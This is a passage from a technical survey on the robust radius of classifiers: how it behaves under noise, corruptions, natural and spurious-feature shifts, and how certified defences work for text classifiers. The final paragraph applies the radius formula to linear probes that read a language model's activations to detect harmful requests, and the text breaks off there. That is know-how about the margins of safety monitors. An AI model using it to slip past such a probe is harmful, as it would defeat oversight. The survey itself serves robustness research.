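A paper should therefore report the change in accuracy for each class and set a limit for these losses too. Each class has fewer images than the full test set, so the limit has to be wider or the test set larger. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, only one of two networks might be correct on 100 images of a class. The uncertainty in the accuracy change for that class is then about 2 points either way. With ten classes, the largest observed loss will also tend to exceed the true loss by chance, so researchers should widen the intervals to allow for ten comparisons or retest the worst class on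 new images.

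## Whether a wider radius helps when the data change

Clean accuracy measures how well a classifier performs on data like its training data, but the data in use are often different, for example because a sensor gets noisier, fog settles on a road, or a hospital buys a new scanner. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. How much a wider radius helps depends mainly on the kind of shift. For Gaussian noise near a flat boundary, a short formula gives the exact benefit.

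### Gaussian noise near a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an input is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance r, and a sensor adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight towards the boundary can change the prediction. That part is a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the input has. The prediction flips when it exceeds r, so

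chance of a flip = Φ(−r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. With σ = 0.25, widening r from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the chance of a flip from 2.3% to 0.13%. At other noise levels, the same widening can be worth much less:

| Noise σ | Flips at r = 0.5 | Flips at r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003% | Practically none |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 35.4% |

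Widening the radius by half makes little difference under weak noise, because the prediction was already safe, or under very strong noise, because even the wider radius is small compared with the noise.

Across a test set, the inputs with the smallest radii cause most of the flips. Suppose half the inputs have a radius of 0.25, half have a radius of 0.75, and σ is 0.25. The mean radius is 0.5, but 8.0% of predictions flip, compared with 2.3% if every input had a radius of 0.5. If training widens the larger radii to 1.25, the mean rises to 0.75 but the flip rate drops only to 7.9%. If it instead widens the smaller radii to 0.75, the mean also rises to 0.75, but the flip rate drops to 0.13%. This difference matters in practice because Ding and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training mostly widened the radii of inputs that were already easy.

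The formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate that if a linear classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, its boundary is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise of that strength has a typical length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the boundary. With only three coordinates, the typical length would be 0.17, less than that distance. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, while the typical size of its component toward the boundary stays the same.

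### How long noise can miss a nearby boundary

As in the linear example, a random change must typically be about √n times as long as the radius to cross a flat boundary. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend this rule to changes that are only partly random. If an attacker can search for the best change, but only within m randomly chosen directions, the shortest change that flips the prediction is about √(n/m) times the radius. An attacker limited to 31 random directions out of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, or about 1%, can still flip the prediction with a fairly short change, about ten times the radius.

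Their theorem also covers boundaries that curve very slightly. For a single random direction, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5 × n × r. For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.5, that is 7,680, while the two most distant possible images are only 55 apart. A boundary that meets this condition is practically flat across the whole range of images. The √n rule can also hold when the condition isn't met, and the better support for it in deep networks comes from experiments, in which Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates are very accurate.

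A radius guarantees very little about noise unless the decision boundary's curvature is limited. A classifier could answer "cat" within 0.5 of a certain photograph and "dog" everywhere else. Its radius at that photograph is 0.5, but noise with σ = 0.1 changes the prediction for practically every noisy copy, because the copies lie about 5.5 away. The prediction is guaranteed to hold for any boundary shape only if the noise is shorter than the radius. On CIFAR-10, this limits σ to about 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3/255.

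Real noise may also favour some directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extends the analysis to sparse noise, rounding noise and Gaussian noise that is correlated across coordinates. For correlated noise and a flat boundary, the formula still works if σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the direction of the boundary, so the length of the noise is a poor guide to its effect. For example, if noise of length 5.54 falls entirely within 30 directions instead of spreading over 3,072, its standard deviation in each of the 30 is 1.01 instead of 0.1. At a radius of 0.5, the chance of a flip then rises from one in 3.5 million to 31% if the direction to the boundary is one of those 30, and drops to zero if it is at right angles to all of them.

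Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested how often random changes find a flip that an attack has already found. For a flat boundary at distance r and changes drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, they prove that

chance of a flip ≤ ½ × (1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2)

With n = 3,072 and changes up to ten times as long as r, the chance is at most one in 10 million. They attacked each test image to find a change that flipped the prediction, then tried 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The first three rows of the table are medians over two-class tasks.

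| Data set | Test images with a known flip | Flipped by a random change, up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Road signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |

The last three columns give the share of images with a known flip whose prediction was also flipped by at least one of the 2,000 random changes. A single random change succeeds much less often, so noise five times as long as a known flip usually leaves the prediction unchanged, and on ImageNet even noise ten times as long usually does.

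The table also shows where the assumption of a flat boundary fails. For CIFAR-10 and changes up to ten times as long, the bound implies that at most 0.02% of images would have at least one success in 2,000 tries, but 40.6% did in the experiment. Either the boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack missed shorter flips. If the true radius were half the length that the attack found, 2,000 tries would almost certainly include a success. Fashion-MNIST also departs from the assumption in the other direction. With 784 pixels and changes up to ten times as long, a flat boundary would give a success for nearly every image, but random changes flipped only 57.4%.

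### Noise tolerance and radius in trained networks

Ford and colleagues compared noise tolerance with distance. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, then estimated the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error with projected gradient descent. They tested ordinary, adversarially trained and noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, and ImageNet networks with and without noise training. Most images lay close to the line that the flat-boundary formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with boundaries farther away than the formula predicts from its noise tolerance.

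Adversarial training and noise training both raised the average distance and the average noise tolerance. Noise training raised noise tolerance more, and adversarial training raised distance more. This is good evidence that a method that widens the radius also helps against Gaussian noise. The distances are upper bounds from one attack, and the search stopped at 1, so the comparison is less informative about images with large radii.

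Results on noise training are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large random changes barely reduced susceptibility to attack and greatly lowered accuracy. They counted the images that could be attacked successfully, while Ford and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest error, which can grow without changing the count much. The two studies also used different networks and training noise.

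A noise test can overlook the nearest boundary. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any class found a flip to "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. Measuring noise errors for a single class can therefore give a reasonable estimate of the distance to that class, but the robust radius depends on the nearest wrong class.

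Another limit holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how quickly a region grows as nearby points are added to it. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.23. To keep half the noisy copies more than 0.5 from any error at the same σ, a classifier must get fewer than one in 3.5 million of them wrong.

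The reverse doesn't hold, because errors can be rare and still lie close to every image, as in the thin-stripes example from the section on proofs. The limit also applies to distances measured from noisy copies, while a published radius is usually measured from the clean image. Even so, Ford and colleagues found that the networks they tested came close to the limit. They recommend checking new defences with noise, which takes little compute, because a method that only masks its gradients tends not to improve accuracy under noise.

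### What a radius guarantees under a shift

If every input moves by less than its own radius, no prediction changes. Accuracy also stays the same if the correct answers don't change. This holds whatever causes the movement and whatever shape the decision boundary has.

A shift that moves most inputs slightly and a few a long way needs a different measure. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that inputs have to travel to turn one distribution into another. Limiting this average is a weaker constraint than limiting every movement. The five inputs from the first section have radii 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, and accuracy on them is 80%. If no input moves by more than 0.08, accuracy can't fall. If only the average is limited, to just over 0.08, the shift can move the input with radius 0.1 and one with radius 0.3 slightly beyond their radii and leave the other three in place.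 Accuracy then drops to 40%.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the worst-case loss when the average distance that inputs move is limited. For each distance, the method finds the most that the loss can rise when any one input moves that far. It then takes the lowest concave curve that stays above these values. For classification error, the drop in accuracy is at most the average movement divided by the smallest radius among the correctly classified inputs. In the example, this upper bound is 0.08/0.1, or 80 percentage points. The theorem also gives a lower bound of 29 points for the worst case, and the exact value is 40. Widening the smallest radius lowers the upper bound more than any other change does.

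The more familiar bound uses a Lipschitz constant L of the loss. If inputs move by ε on average, the average loss rises by at most L × ε. Chu notes that such bounds are often too pessimistic because L must hold even where the loss is steepest. Estimates based on the gradient at each input are closer for tiny shifts, but they aren't upper bounds.

These results start from a particular sample. Extending them to all future inputs means adding the distance between the sample and the population it came from. In n dimensions, a sample of N examples has a distance that shrinks roughly as N^(−1/n). For n = 3,072, a thousand times as many examples reduce it by about 0.2%. Photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so the distance probably shrinks faster than this, but nobody knows how much faster.

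Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, study how training should allow for a shift. For ordinary training, their bound on the excess loss after a shift grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance, and they give an example in which the loss itself grows this way. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the worst average loss over every distribution within some distance of the training data. Suppose the constant of proportionality, L, is 2 and the data shift by 0.5. The part of the bound due to the shift is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for ordinary training. If training allowed for a shift of 0.3, only the remaining 0.2 counts, and this part falls to 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. However, the allowance adds a penalty that grows with its size, so a very large allowance can do more harm than good. Adversarial training with a fixed budget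 is a related method that limits the largest movement instead of the average.

A second method, robust satisficing, sets a target for the average loss and then makes the loss rise as slowly as possible with distance. Li and colleagues find that the first method does better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, while the second can do better when the direction is known but the size has been badly underestimated. Their experiments concern stock ordering rather than image classification. They also cite a result that no method can reliably protect against arbitrary shifts if nothing is known about them.

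### Shifts that fall outside the guarantee

Many everyday changes are much larger than any radius that training has achieved. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it 5.5 in ℓ2. Replacing a background that fills half the image moves it at least 11.8 if the values there change by 0.3 on average. Typical ℓ2 budgets are 0.5 or less. A radius of 0.5 therefore doesn't determine whether such a change will alter the prediction.

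A classifier's radii around its training photographs don't describe what it does with photographs from a new subgroup, because these aren't small alterations of the old ones. For example, a classifier might learn about cows from photographs taken in fields and then be shown a cow on a beach.

Class frequencies can change without any input moving. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on one class, which makes up 90% of the data, and 60% accurate on the other. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If the two classes become equally common, accuracy falls to 77.5%, even though every prediction and radius stays the same. This shift is large in Wasserstein distance because it amounts to turning inputs of one class into inputs of the other. Wider radii would help here only if they came with better accuracy on the second class.

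Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace distance in pixels with distance in the settings of a generative model. They handle changes such as fog as follows:

1. Train a generative network on pairs of ordinary and changed images, so that it can produce versions of a given image with more or less fog. A short list of numbers, z, controls the result.
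2. Define the allowed changes as everything that the generator can produce while the length of z stays below a limit.
3. Attach the generator to the front of the classifier, so that the two form one network whose input is z.
4. Use a verifier to prove that no z within the limit changes the prediction, or to find one that does.

The generator's last layer usually contains S-shaped functions, which most verifiers can't handle precisely. Wu's team encloses each one between straight lines. If the verifier then reports a flip that the real network doesn't produce, the method tightens the enclosure around that point and runs the verifier again. The team applied the method to changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur on MNIST, and to brightness and fog on CIFAR-10. Training methods designed for a particular shift gave much higher certified robustness to that shift than other methods did.

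Such a proof covers only the changes the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover dense fog if the generator never learned to produce it. The same limit on z can also allow different amounts of change for different generators and different images, because the generator rescales z for each image. Two certified limits are therefore comparable only if they come from the same generator. A failed proof is still useful, because a person can look at the image it produces and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault.

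### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Most experiments on corrupted images use the test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They corrupted standard test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, weather effects and changes in contrast, each at five levels of severity. The ImageNet version is called ImageNet-C, and the CIFAR-10 version is called CIFAR-10-C.

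Adversarial training helps with some of these corruptions and hurts with others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) attributes the difference to how finely a corruption varies across the image. Noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, so it alters mostly fine detail. Networks trained adversarially or on noisy images handle it better than ordinary networks do. Fog and reduced contrast alter broad areas together, and the same networks handle these worse than ordinary networks do.

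Two invented classifiers for images of two pixels show how this can happen. One predicts its class when x₁ − x₂ is positive, so it relies on a detail. The other predicts its class when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.4, so it relies on overall brightness. Both classify the image (0.9, 0.8) correctly. Reducing contrast pulls every pixel towards a mid-grey of 0.5.

| Classifier relies on | ℓ2 radius | Flips under noise with σ = 0.1 | Loss of contrast that causes a flip |
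|---|---|---|---|
| The difference between the pixels | 0.07 | 24% | None short of uniform grey |
| Their overall brightness | 0.21 | 1.7% | 43% |

The second classifier has three times the radius and is far more robust to noise, but it misclassifies the input when contrast falls by 43%. Training that enlarges the radius favours the second kind of feature, as Prach and Lampert's experiment with image components suggested. These features are broad, and changes in fog and contrast affect them.

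An average over all 15 corruptions can hide losses. If accuracy rises by 20 points on each of three kinds of noise, falls by 15 points on both fog and contrast, and stays the same on the other ten, the average rises by 2 points. Someone who needs a classifier for a road camera would still be worse off with this classifier, so the result for each corruption matters more than the average.

The size of the training budget also matters. Kireev and colleagues (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, found that adversarial training is a strong baseline on these test sets if one picks the budget for that purpose. They explain that it can beat training on Gaussian noise because a network trained at one noise level can become specialised to that level and do badly on other corruptions. They improved their results further by measuring the size of a change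 with a learned estimate of how different two images look, instead of a norm. So a budget that gives the best robust accuracy at 8/255 may not be the best for corruptions, and a paper that reports gains in both should show that the same trained network achieves them.

The evidence on corruptions fits the noise formula better than it fits a general claim that a wider radius helps with shifts. A wider radius helps most against disturbances that resemble many small, independent changes. For broad changes in lighting or weather, the features the network relies on matter more than the distance to its decision boundary.

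### Natural shifts and effective robustness

Corruptions are computer-made alterations of existing test images. A natural shift comes from new photographs, such as pictures taken in different places or collected a few years later. Comparing classifiers on such data is awkward because those with higher clean accuracy usually also do better on the new photographs. Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separate the two effects:

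effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy that the clean accuracy predicts

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to many ordinarily trained classifiers. Suppose this curve is a straight line, on which classifiers with 76% clean accuracy reach 63% on the new photographs and those with 70% reach 55%. The line then predicts 47% for an adversarially trained network with 64% clean accuracy. If the network reaches 49%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

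But this network is still 14 points less accurate on the new photographs than the ordinary network with 76% clean accuracy. Effective robustness measures whether a method improves accuracy on shifted data beyond what its clean accuracy would suggest. Someone choosing a classifier also needs the actual accuracy on the shifted data, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in that accuracy when the method is added to an existing classifier. Relative robustness would be −14 points here if the ordinary network were the starting point. Because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, its effective robustness can easily be positive while its relative robustness is negative.

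Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts, where most methods gave no effective robustness. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it still left a large gap. The models date from 2020 or earlier, before today's large pretrained models, but the study is direct evidence against assuming that a wider radius will help with new photographs.

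*OODRobustBench* (2024) tests whether robustness survives a shift in the data. It attacks classifiers on both ordinary and shifted test data and measures their robust accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct and stay correct under small changes to the input. The benchmark covers 706 robust models, 23 shifts in the data and six kinds of attack that the models weren't trained for. Robust accuracy fell sharply under shift, but models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary data also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted data, and the relation was nearly linear. A method that raises robust accuracy on the usual benchmark will therefore probably raise it under shift too, though from a lower level. Extrapolating from this relation, the researchers concluded that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted data.

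The two studies measure different things, so their results are compatible. On new photographs, a classifier trained for a wider radius can keep part of its advantage under attack, yet be no more accurate than one with ordinary training when nobody attacks either.

### When a feature misleads a minority

Some shifts change which groups are common. In Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs, most training pictures show water birds against water and land birds against land. A classifier can score well on these pictures by using the background, but then fails on a water bird photographed on land. The background is called a spurious feature because it correlates with the correct label but doesn't determine it.

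Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse how training on altered data affects this reliance. In their model, a core feature always matches the label, a spurious feature matches it for a share ζ of the training data, and both have Gaussian noise. A feature is more separable, meaning easier to learn from, when its averages for the two classes are further apart relative to the noise. In the balanced test data, the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

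Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so the researchers train a linear classifier on clean data, use it to alter the data once, and train a second classifier on the altered data. Their main measure is the second classifier's balanced accuracy minus the first's, on the same test data. It does not measure the gap between the groups.

The following example shows that a wider radius may or may not help in this model. The spurious feature matches the label for 95% of the training data, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the allowed ℓ∞ change is 0.2. One feature averages +1 or −1 and the other +2 or −2, depending on the class or background.

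| Easier feature | Training data | Accuracy, background matches | Accuracy, background misleads | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Clean | 98.1% | 28.0% | 63.1% |
| Spurious | Altered | 98.7% | 10.9% | 54.8% |
| Core | Clean | 98.7% | 94.1% | 96.4% |
| Core | Altered | 98.6% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

An ℓ∞ change weakens every feature by the same amount. Taking 0.2 off an average of 1 removes a fifth of that feature's signal, while taking it off an average of 2 removes a tenth. So in these two cases the second classifier relies more on whichever feature was already easier. If that feature is the background, training on altered data harms the minority. This harm would barely show up in a test on data like the training set. In the first case, accuracy on clean data with the original 95% mix changes by less than half a percentage point.

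Wang and colleagues study these effects with a budget of 0.01. When the background is the easier feature and the correlation is strong, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes can lower balanced accuracy. When the correlation is moderate, ℓ∞ changes raise balanced accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. They can also raise it when the correlation is strong if the core feature is easier. The few gains from ℓ2 changes in the experiments showed no consistent pattern and were probably noise. The findings refine a 2022 result by Moayeri and colleagues, who described a general trade-off for ℓ1 and ℓ2 training and a conditional one for ℓ∞.

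Standard adversarial training, which uses a new attack at every step, gave similar results. However, all the experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. It is hard to measure how separable the bird and the background are in photographs, so the theory can't predict the effect for a given data set. It does give a good reason to report accuracy for each group before and after robust training.

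### How far the learned distribution can move

A user may also want to know which individual predictions to trust after a shift. *Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) proposes a method of the same name that applies the idea of a radius to the classifier's learned probability distribution. The method keeps the input fixed and measures how much the distribution has to change before the prediction for that input changes.

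The method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability for every combination of a class and a set of features. They predict the class with the highest joint probability. In its simplest version, the method replaces a share ε of the learned distribution with an arbitrary one. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some replacement produces a different class or a tie.

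Suppose a classifier gives a patient's symptoms a joint probability of 0.06 with flu and 0.02 with a cold. The most damaging replacement puts all its probability on a cold with exactly these symptoms. The two classes tie when

(1 − ε) × 0.06 = (1 − ε) × 0.02 + ε

which gives ε = 0.04/1.04, or 0.038. In general, if D is the difference between the two highest joint probabilities, the robustness is D/(1 + D). It can never exceed one half.

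Robustness can rank predictions differently from confidence. In the example, if we count only these two illnesses, the probability of flu given the symptoms is 0.06/0.08 = 75%. For a second patient with rarer symptoms, the joint probabilities might be 0.006 and 0.001. The classifier is 86% confident in this case, but the robustness is only 0.005. Because the classifier was trained on few such patients, a small error in the learned distribution could reverse the second prediction despite its higher confidence.

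Detavernier and De Bock tested the idea on artificial data with three classes and four features. They used a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that the features are independent within each class. This assumption allows a second version of the measure, which alters each of the classifier's component distributions separately and finds the critical ε by bisection. They trained on 25, 50 or 100 examples. To create a shift, they mixed up to 40% of a random distribution into the training data. Each setting used 100 training sets and the same 1,000 test examples. They ranked the test predictions by each measure and calculated the accuracy of the most trusted ones.

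With larger training sets and no shift, both robustness measures did about as well as five common measures of uncertainty. As the training sets shrank and the shift grew, the uncertainty measures got worse much faster. The robustness measures got considerably worse only in the hardest setting, and their results varied less from one training set to another. This is encouraging, but the data were simple enough that every possible input could be listed, and the classifier was very different from a modern network.

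A later paper, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026), extends the method to real data and to generative forests, a stronger classifier that combines many decision trees into one joint distribution. It also tries other measures of how far a distribution has moved. Total variation distance lets a probability change by a fixed amount δ, whatever its size. With chi-squared divergence, the allowed change depends on the size of the probability. At δ = 0.04, a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.14 under total variation and to 0.16 under chi-squared divergence. A probability of 0.001 can rise to 0.041 under total variation but only to about 0.007 under chi-squared divergence. As with norms on inputs, values from different distances aren't comparable.

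On 11 benchmark data sets, rejecting the least robust predictions raised accuracy on the rest. The table gives average accuracy for generative forests after rejecting a quarter or nine tenths of the predictions.

| Measure used to reject predictions | 25% rejected | 90% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, total variation | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| Robustness, chi-squared | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| Total uncertainty from an ensemble | 86.5% | 87.8% |
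| Uncertainty about the model, from an ensemble | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| Highest class probability | 85.3% | 81.4% |

For the forests, the highest class probability did worst. Accuracy fell as the threshold became stricter, so the most confident predictions were not the most accurate. The robustness measures were competitive with the ensemble measures and don't require training the classifier again on several resampled versions of the data, as an ensemble does. For naive Bayes, the differences between measures were much smaller. Detavernier and De Bock don't name a best measure because the ranking depends on the classifier and on how many predictions one rejects.

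These tests involved no deliberate shift, so the evidence that the measure withstands one comes from earlier work, such as the 2025 experiment. A prediction with a high value can also be wrong, just as a wide radius can surround a wrong answer. In that case, the classifier would make the same mistake even if it had learned a somewhat different distribution.

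## Text classifiers and classifiers that read a model's activations

A text can't change by a tiny amount in any direction the way a photograph can. The smallest possible change is one character, which often produces a misspelling or a different word. Texts also vary in length, so the usual norms don't directly apply. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Other researchers count changed words, or measure how far words move in an embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers.

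When distance is a count of edits, the robust radius is a whole number. If making up to two edits never changes the prediction, the radius is at least three, although papers on text call this a certified radius of two. A count of edits also ignores meaning. For some sentences, a classifier should change its prediction after a single edit. For example, deleting "not" from "the plot was not dull" reverses the meaning.

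### A sentence whose smallest flip is one word

Suppose a film review classifier gives each word a vector (a, b), sums 3a + 4b over all the words in a review, and predicts "positive" when the total is above zero.

| Word | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| slow | (−1, −0.5) | −5 |
| charming | (2, 0.5) | 8 |
| enchanting | (0.9, 1.5) | 8.7 |
| pleasant | (1, 0) | 3 |
| Any other word or misspelling | (0, 0) | 0 |

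"The plot was slow but charming" scores 3. Replacing "charming" with "pleasant" lowers the score to −2 and flips the prediction, although most readers would still call the review positive. The radius is therefore one word. Measured in characters, it is also one, because deleting the "i" in "charming" leaves a word the classifier doesn't recognise and lowers the score to −5.

In embedding space, the linear formula gives a distance of 3/5 = 0.6 if only the vector for "charming" can move. The prediction flips at (1.64, 0.02), but no word has that vector. If all six vectors can move, each needs to shift by only 0.1, for a total ℓ2 distance of 0.245, but the shifted vectors don't match a real sentence either. The smallest change that flips the prediction using actual words has a distance of 1.12.

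Only some points in embedding space correspond to real sentences. A proof that the prediction stays the same at every point within some distance also covers every word substitution within that distance. But a changed prediction found by moving vectors freely may occur at a point that matches no sentence, so its distance is not an upper bound on the distance to the nearest real sentence that changes the prediction.

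In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore search for upper bounds among real words only. Their lower bounds cover the whole region around the text, including points that don't correspond to any meaningful text. For some film reviews, the lower bound exceeded the width of the embedding space, which proved that replacing one particular word with any other could not change the prediction.

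### Certificates for word substitutions

To certify a text against word substitutions, researchers list the allowed replacements for each word, draw a box around their vectors, and use interval bounds to limit the scores the network can give anywhere in the box. The box also contains points that aren't words. For example, if "enchanting" is the only allowed replacement for "charming" and the two possible sentences score 3 and 3.7, the prediction can't change. But the box has a corner at (0.9, 0.5), where the score would be −0.3, so the certificate fails.

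Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, reduce this problem by training the network to rearrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit more closely. They allow up to eight similar words as replacements for each word, which gives a typical film review from the IMDB data set about 10^31 variants. These are their results for a convolutional network on 1,000 reviews:

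| Training | Accuracy under a search for bad substitutions | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added to the data | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

Training with interval bounds therefore raised robust accuracy by at least 66 points, though only against the listed substitutions. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. The network trained with interval bounds reached only 86% on its own training reviews, so it had trouble fitting the data. By contrast, Prach and Lampert's image networks fitted their training images robustly but failed on new ones.

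The lists of similar words can't simply become groups of words that the classifier treats as identical. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of 50,000 words ended up in one group, which included both "good" and "bad".

Interval bounds also become looser in deeper networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they were too loose to certify anything for BERT, a widely used language network. Smoothing avoids this problem because it needs only the network's predictions. SAFER, a smoothing method, averages predictions over random synonym substitutions. According to the same paper, which proposes a rival method, SAFER gained some robustness, but its clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes this to random substitutions that connect unrelated words, like the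 chains that linked "good" to "bad".

### Certificates for insertions, deletions and replacements

Lipschitz bounds also apply to text if they limit how much the score can change per edit. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives such a limit for convolutional networks that read characters. The certified radius is the margin divided by this limit, rounded down to a whole number of edits.

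With text, one can sometimes check every possible change, which is not feasible for photographs. A news summary in the AG-News data set has at most 85,686 variants within one character edit, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the classifier on all of them.

| AG-News, clean accuracy 74.8% | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 62.2% | 46.5% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 62.1% | Too many variants to check |
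| Certified accuracy | 38.8% | 13.9% |

With one edit, the attack missed almost nothing, so the looseness of the proof explains nearly all of the gap between 62.2% and 38.8%. The certificate takes about 0.01 seconds per text, while the full check takes 29 seconds.

Limiting how fast the scores can change lowered accuracy on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, from 86–89% with ordinary training to 63–67%. Always giving the same answer would score 55.7%. The method also doesn't yet apply to transformers, the design behind current language models. Their scores have no finite limit on how fast they can change, and they read tokens (words or pieces of words), so changing one character can alter how the text splits into tokens.

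Smoothing by deletion works for transformers. *CERT-ED* (2024) makes many shortened copies of a text by deleting each token at random with a fixed probability, then takes the most common prediction across the copies. The method only deletes tokens, but its certificate also covers insertions and replacements, because two texts that differ by a few tokens often become identical once those tokens are deleted.

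Suppose the method deletes each token with probability 0.9, and 80% of the copies are classified as "sports". If someone replaces r tokens, all the original versions disappear from a copy with probability 0.9^r, and what remains could equally have come from the altered text. In the worst case, every other copy voted "sports" before and votes for another class now. The share for "sports" is therefore still at least

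0.8 − (1 − 0.9^r)

This is 0.529 for three replacements and 0.456 for four, so three replacements can't change the majority. Insertions and deletions do less damage.

A deletion rate of 90% leaves about 20 tokens of a 200-token review but only two of a 20-token sentence. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a higher rate for longer texts. Compared with earlier smoothed classifiers, this increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered clean accuracy by 0 to 2%, not counting the accuracy lost to smoothing itself.

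Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to roughly five more token edits. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 200-token text has about 10 million variants with one replaced token, and each additional edit multiplies the count by several million.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training for images uses gradients to perturb the input, which requires an input that can change continuously. Words can't, so text methods usually perturb the word vectors instead. FreeLB and SMART, both from around 2020, do this while fine-tuning a pretrained language model for a task. FreeLB takes several gradient steps that raise the loss and trains on the perturbed vectors from each step. SMART penalises changes in the prediction when the vectors move slightly, much as TRADES does for images.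 Like AdvProp, both were meant largely to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

The film-review example shows why it is hard to choose a budget for this training. A budget of 0.3 per word is too small to cover a change from "charming" to "pleasant", which is 1.12 away. A budget of 1.12 covers it, but also lets all six vectors move that far at once, which can lower the score by up to 33.6, far more than the 3 needed to change the prediction. Most of those combinations don't correspond to any sentence, so the training would reduce the network's accuracy to make it robust to changes that nobody can type.

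Huang and colleagues later noted that certificates in embedding space typically don't cover even small edit distances. An earlier paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), checked every allowed substitution and found weaknesses in adversarially trained networks that networks trained for verification didn't have. The certified results above come from test texts of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show whether a robust text classifier also does better on, for example, reviews from another website.

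### Probes: an exact radius in the wrong space

A language model turns a text into activations, which are lists of several thousand numbers, one list for each token at each layer. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one such list, for instance to detect harmful requests before the model answers. The probe's radius in activation space is exactly the absolute value of its score divided by the norm of its weights. If the probe first divides each number in the list by its standard deviation, the formula uses the norm of the weights after dividing them by the same standard deviations.

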